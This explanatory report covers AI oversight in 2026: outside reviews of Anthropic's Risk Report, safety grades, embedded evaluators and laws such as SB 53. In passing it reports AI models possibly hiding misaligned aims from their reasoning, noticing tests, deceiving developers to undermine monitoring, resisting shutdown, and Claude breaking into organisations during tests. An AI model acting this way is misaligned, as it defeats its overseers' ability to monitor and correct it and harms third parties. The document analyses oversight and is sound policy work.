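Anthropic also dealt with many of METR's other criticisms. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor. METR's main remaining objection was that Claude Opus 4 might have learned to leave misaligned aims out of its written reasoning without having to think about hiding them. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

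METR had to rely mostly on facts that Anthropic supplied. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched Anthropic's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

METR judged that the cuts from the public version were reasonable because they protected commercial secrets or information that could help people misuse the models. But it asked Anthropic to summarise one withheld passage that was important to the argument, and Anthropic did.

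METR gave Anthropic a general veto over publishing the 2026 review of the automated research section while they were still piloting the process. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything. METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove only sensitive details.

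### Who can order a review?

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the responsible scaling officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds.

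Anthropic itself decides whether its models can automate AI research, and METR found its February evidence on that question inadequate. If a company underestimated its models, it would also exempt itself from the review most likely to expose the mistake. The Trust has the power to request a review anyway, but according to both thezvi and The Next Web, it had not done so when Anthropic published the August report. thezvi thinks the Trust should at least request one next time.

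Anthropic's August report received some outside scrutiny after publication. METR published a review of the misalignment section on 20 October, 67 days after the report came out, and a review of the automated research section on 5 November. The reviews cover two of the report's four threat models, leaving out the two on chemical and biological weapons.

Under Anthropic's policy, formal reviewers should comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. They can publish their criticisms, including of Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they don't reveal its confidential information. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. Anthropic has also committed to a yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether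 its ratings were right.

Employees are another possible check. Anthropic promises to share the full report with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, which gives the company some reason not to publish a version they would recognise as misleading.

### Grading a company's management

Most developers have never allowed an outsider to make an assessment like METR's, but outsiders can still grade what these companies publish about how they manage risk. In 2025, researchers graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

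The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than written policies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall result and three of the areas.

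| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

A grade for management mostly reflects how hard a company tries to control its risk, and the companies with the most dangerous models have the most risk to control. The grades therefore don't show that Mistral is the most dangerous company and Anthropic the least. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company's models could do 100 units of harm a year and its safeguards prevent 95% of it, while another company's weaker models could do 2 units and it has no safeguards. The first company deserves a much better grade,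 even though it leaves 5 units of risk and the second leaves 2.

The index also measures several things that have little to do with catastrophe, including watermarking, user privacy, whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. These may be reasonable things to want from an AI company, but a developer could improve its grade on them without making a catastrophe less likely.

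Events soon after the cut-off date show how incomplete public evidence can be. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, with credit for its broad testing and its work with outside testers, but some of its staff had already seen the warning signs of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic ranked first overall, although its biology filters had been off for contractors for eleven months, until April. Neither company had disclosed these failures by 3 June, so the reviewers couldn't have taken them into account.

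The institute's grades are still useful because they compare companies openly, which METR avoided, and cover developers that no outsider has assessed from within. The institute also keeps most of its indicators the same between editions, so readers can see that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Poor management is itself a warning sign, because a company that doesn't look for failures is unlikely to find them.

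### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

The best argument for auditing a whole organisation is that several of the failures of 2026 would have been visible to someone who could read the company's internal messages and ask staff what they had seen. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, warns that results become less reliable as testers move from one model to a system and then to many agents. This is a problem for predicting behaviour, but some questions about a company are easier to answer than questions about a model. An auditor can try a filter to find out whether it is on for contractors, and read messages to find out whether anyone followed up a warning.

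METR wants periodic outside assessment of internal AI use throughout the industry. Anthropic goes further in its policy and recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this by voluntary agreement until governments set up such a system.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

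Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably also struggle to qualify as a reviewer of Anthropic's Risk Reports, because Anthropic's own policy excludes reviewers with conflicts of interest.

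The arrangement with METR is much closer to what Amodei promised. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six can publish their views on the company's risk, incidents and practices without its approval. They work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

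According to El Badil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. All four have short projects with an agreed scope:

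- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It had wanted to make a broader survey and to analyse internal incidents.
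- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which thezvi compares to contract work.

The table compares the terms of METR's spring pilot with those of the two most detailed arrangements since.

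| | METR's pilot at four companies | METR inside Anthropic | Apollo inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal models with their raw reasoning; information the companies supplied | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
| Can the company prevent publication? | Not of the public report, but it could leave silently and withhold its own non-public facts | No, but it can require cuts in narrow categories agreed beforehand | It can request cuts of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
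| Can the evaluator reveal that something is missing? | Yes, though METR did so only for cuts it considered highly relevant | Yes, without giving the content | Yes, including how the cuts affect its conclusions |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, a restriction that could matter more than Apollo's other terms. Apollo can reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. But many of the most useful facts about a company, such as who ignored a warning, might exist only in somebody's memory. thezvi adds that the evaluators can't access OpenAI's internal chat and can talk only to certain people, and that none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

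Employees may also hesitate to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk. OpenAI disputes his account and says outside assessors remain a core part of its safety work. According to thezvi, all three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

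Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can choose their evaluators, set the scope of the work and decide whether to renew it. OpenAI and Transluce, for example, intend to carry out a second, broader assessment in early 2027, with information on how test results affect release decisions.

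## Does the law ask about the model or the developer?

Bank examiners are independent because laws give them authority over the bank as a whole. Laws on advanced AI mostly focus on individual models. They apply to a developer once it trains a model with enough computing power, and much of what the developer must then publish is about that model. Some newer duties cover more of the company, especially its internal use of AI, but no law passed so far seems to require a developer to assess its total catastrophic risk.

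### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest argument for basing regulation on the company. They want statutes to cover the large businesses that develop the most advanced AI, which they estimate to be five to ten firms in the United States, and to address each firm's risky activities together.

Their main objection to model-based laws concerns the trigger, the condition that brings a developer under the law. The usual trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. No research had found that models become especially dangerous at that point. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to pick out the next generation of models.

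The number began to look like a poor guide almost immediately. In September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI introduced o1, which improved on earlier models largely by reasoning at length before it answered. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it.

Compute is also getting harder to count. Developers train models partly on text that other models have written, and it isn't obvious whether the computing behind that text belongs in the total. The same goes for training runs that fail and restart, and for any future model that keeps learning after release. Legislators could settle these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to choose a counting method that kept it below. Toner and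 Fist, who summarised an earlier series of expert workshops on regulating advanced AI, cite a precedent in American finance, where some customers split large payments because institutions must report transactions above $10,000.

A law could instead apply whenever a model shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not looking for such abilities. Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness, since it requires outside review only if the company has concluded that a model can automate AI research.

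They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or a company might quietly abolish an internal check. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, for instance if one is a skilled agent that doesn't know how to make biological weapons and the other is much weaker but does.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug companies. What a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug riskier, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Anthropic's contractors used models without biology filters for eleven months, which fits the comparison well because the fault was in a company setting and not in the models.

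They also disfavor laws that regulate uses of AI. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, might have required a business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's algorithm would affect who saw the advertisement. Such laws would also place duties on AI developers' customers, who can't easily find or fix a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training.

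### What would bring a company under the law?

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest research spending as an example of a trigger. The law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They expect such a figure to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

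They don't endorse particular duties, but they describe options ranging from publishing information to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent auditors before its riskiest decisions. They also suggest that developers could report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of their models, and give extra notice of major decisions. Nobody would then have to define a "new model", which is hard when developers constantly retrain and combine old ones. Anthropic's Risk Reports later took much the same form, with updates between reports.

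Existing and proposed laws combine the two kinds of trigger. California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law by the American advocacy group ARI, has the same compute threshold and also requires that the developer spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The next table applies the three triggers to hypothetical developers.

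| Invented developer | California's SB 53 | $1 billion in research spending | ARI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a model trained above 10²⁶; revenue of $5 billion; spends $8 billion on research | Fully covered | Covered | Covered |
| Runs dozens of models, each trained just below 10²⁶; revenue of $2 billion; spends $3 billion on research | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Uses one model above 10²⁶ internally and sells nothing; spends $2 billion on research, half of it on training | Lightly covered | Covered | Covered |
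| Copies a leading model's skill in biology for $20 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The third developer shows a weakness in California's revenue test. It might have the most powerful model in the world, but the state's rules on internal use wouldn't apply to it because it has no customers.

### Small firms, open models and customers

No trigger in the table applies to the fourth developer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the leaders, they say, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure against attack.

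California's legislators foresaw the same problem. In the text that AGORA reproduces, they found that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that this could require another law. Distillation makes this more likely to happen soon, because a company can copy some of a model's abilities for far less than it cost to develop them. Specialised models are another gap, since the sample wording from Ball and Ramakrishnan covers only general-purpose AI. Toner and Fist mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as the sort of narrow system that could pose serious risks in a more advanced form.

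A large company might also try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. This seems less worrying, because courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, and there are so few leading AI firms that an attempt would be easy to spot.

The argument is harder to apply to open models. A law aimed at companies can govern the decision to publish a model's weights, but once the weights are public, the developer can't switch on a filter or ban a user. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasoning, a thorough check of the model before publication should therefore matter more than later inspections of the company. A spending threshold also wouldn't cover someone who removes a published model's refusals for a few thousand dollars.

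The third difficulty is that customers can create dangers the developer may never see. If a hospital or power company lets an AI agent act without supervision, only that customer can put a person back in charge. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules on particular uses may sometimes be warranted. Their argument is much stronger for dangers that start inside the developer, such as misalignment, stolen research and unsafe testing, which a law on uses would also handle worst.

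### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law less than three months after Ball and Ramakrishnan published their paper. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill called it much narrower than SB 1047 and described its approach as "very light-touch", with transparency as the main tool. Whether the law applies depends partly on the model, but several of its duties concern the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

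Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that applies to all its frontier models, meaning those above the compute threshold. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents, but the company chooses the content. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that model, which it can do in the system card.

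The law comes closest to a developer-wide assessment in its rules on internal use. The framework must cover "assessing and managing catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also reassess its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively internally, so this reassessment can happen before a public release.

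The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Because the requirement refers to models in the plural, one assessment could cover them all. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the public will get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on safety incidents, but it won't include these summaries.

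Under SB 53, a developer doesn't "deploy" a model when it gives an outsider access mainly to develop or evaluate it. In two of the failures of 2026, giving outsiders access therefore probably wasn't deployment. Anthropic's contractors were rating answers to help develop its models, and Claude broke into real organisations during an outside firm's tests. The legal definition of catastrophic risk includes development and use, so a good framework would deal with both cases, but the reports that developers must publish at release needn't mention either.

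The duty to report incidents is narrow too. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The conduct of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack might have qualified. Claude's break-ins probably didn't, and a filter that someone left switched off certainly wouldn't.

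The ban on false statements may be the strongest legal check on a voluntary document such as a Risk Report. The law forbids developers to mislead people in any important way about how much catastrophic risk their frontier models pose or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company called its risk "low" while its own staff had good evidence that it was high, the state might have a case. But the ban relies on the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, so it might not cover a misleading claim about a slow shift of power between countries.

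### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, rather than California's 15 days, and a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Putting AI developers under a financial regulator fits the comparison with banks, though the office won't have a bank examiner's powers.

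Illinois' SB 315 requires an annual audit from 2028, which California's law does not. How much the audit achieves will depend on what auditors compare the company with. ARI distinguishes compliance, which is whether a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy, which is whether the framework is good enough. It complains that the state laws requiring published frameworks don't guarantee adequacy. For example, a framework might promise filters on every platform that the company considers a risk. Anthropic had not considered its contractors' platforms a risk, so under such a framework an auditor who checked only for compliance could have passed it while the filters there were off.

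The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then assess and reduce the systemic risks that could come from developing, selling or using the model. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company writes two main documents, a framework for the whole company and a report on each model. In the report, the company decides whether that model's systemic risks are acceptable.

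The Code allows a joint report on several models if nobody could understand the assessment of one without the others. That could cover a pair of models that work together, but this provision does not require a developer to add up the risk from related models. The European rules also depend on a company putting a model on the market. Assessment under the Code begins during development, so it covers some internal use, but it may not cover a model that never leaves the company.

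The table compares the laws with ARI's proposal.

| | Who is covered | What must be assessed | Does internal use count? | Can several models be assessed together? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained above 10²⁶; for most duties, only those with revenue above $500 million | Each new model at release; risk from internal use | Yes | Yes for internal use; release summaries concern one model | The state receives reports, but requires no audit |
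| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California | Yes | Much as in California | An office in the financial regulator |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ | The systemic risks of each model | In part | Yes, if the assessments depend on each other | The EU's AI Office, often with outside evaluators |
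| ARI's proposal | Developers of models trained above 10²⁶ that spent at least $100 million on training in a year | Five areas of risk, and the automation of AI research | Yes | Yes for the automation of research | Government examiners |

A developer could satisfy California's law without combining its results. It might publish a favourable summary for each of five models and send the state another on internal use, and nobody would have to judge the company's overall risk from the six together. None of the summaries would cover the company's effect on its rivals. The European Code does require the developer to reach a verdict, but only on each model separately.

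Legislators have reasons not to require a figure for a company's overall risk. Nobody can calculate one reliably, and a court could hardly decide whether it counted as "low". But a law could require the company to list every route by which people or software reach its models, say which safeguards operate on each, and explain its conclusion about the overall risk. An inspector can check such a list much more easily than a probability.

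### The White House accord and Congress

The only federal agreement so far is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it left room for later regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. An auditor can look at a whole company, so in form the accord is closer to a developer-wide assessment than most of the laws are. But a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

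The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, defines the developers it covers by the models they train, and applies only to those that train models above 10²⁶ operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the original version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that included outside audits and incident reporting. That would have made it very hard for other states to copy Illinois' audits. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would not override stricter state laws, but she hasn't released the full text.

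*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the rewritten bill would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. This requirement would be a clear step towards assessing the company, because testing a finished model can't establish how far AI has taken over the developer's research. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

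ARI's proposal would go further in the same direction. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how much of their research AI does and how people oversee it, and would report important changes within four business days. They would also have to publish risk reports regularly, including after a model's release. Government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks, would inspect each company as well as test its models. ARI wants both because examiners can learn from a test that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, and from an inspection that the company never ran the test.

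ARI also recommends an emergency power to halt the development, internal use or release of a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly blocks some releases, using criteria it hasn't specified. If so, the federal government is deciding model by model, and developers have no published standard to follow and no reason to assess anything beyond the individual model.

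None of this is close to becoming law. In early December, Congress had no consensus on the main elements of a bill. The ideas under discussion include continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for certain companies' systems. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, but the president has resisted limits on the industry. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees some openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

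### What a prospectus tells investors

Securities law already requires a company to describe its risks as a whole, but for the benefit of people who might buy its shares. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 for its initial public offering. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. They include the possibilities that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models could resist being shut down, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and protect them.

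Anthropic's 93 pages of warnings to investors are not evidence that it is unusually dangerous. Companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since investors can sue over a material risk that a prospectus left out. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes risk factors as things that could hurt shareholders' investments, and Anthropic's range from rogue AI to trouble keeping staff. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its risks in only 38 pages, yet xAI did far worse than Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index.

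The same development can even increase the danger to investors while reducing the danger to the public. Anthropic warns that an accident at any leading developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, but those rules might make the public safer. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. On that reading, the risk to shareholders is that AI research automates itself too slowly, while the public may have more to fear from it happening too fast.

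Shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion goes bankrupt because its model causes a disaster. Its shareholders lose $1 trillion whether the disaster costs the world $2 trillion or $20 trillion. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Much of the cost would therefore probably fall on people who own no shares in the developer.

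A prospectus can still help an outsider judge the company. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a September draft, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic says its models may be aware of its tests and calls this a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. thezvi thinks the final filing plays down both existential risk and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also concludes from it that the founders can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust through a special class of share if they have the employees' support. The Trust's independence matters to people other than shareholders because it can request outside reviews of Risk Reports.
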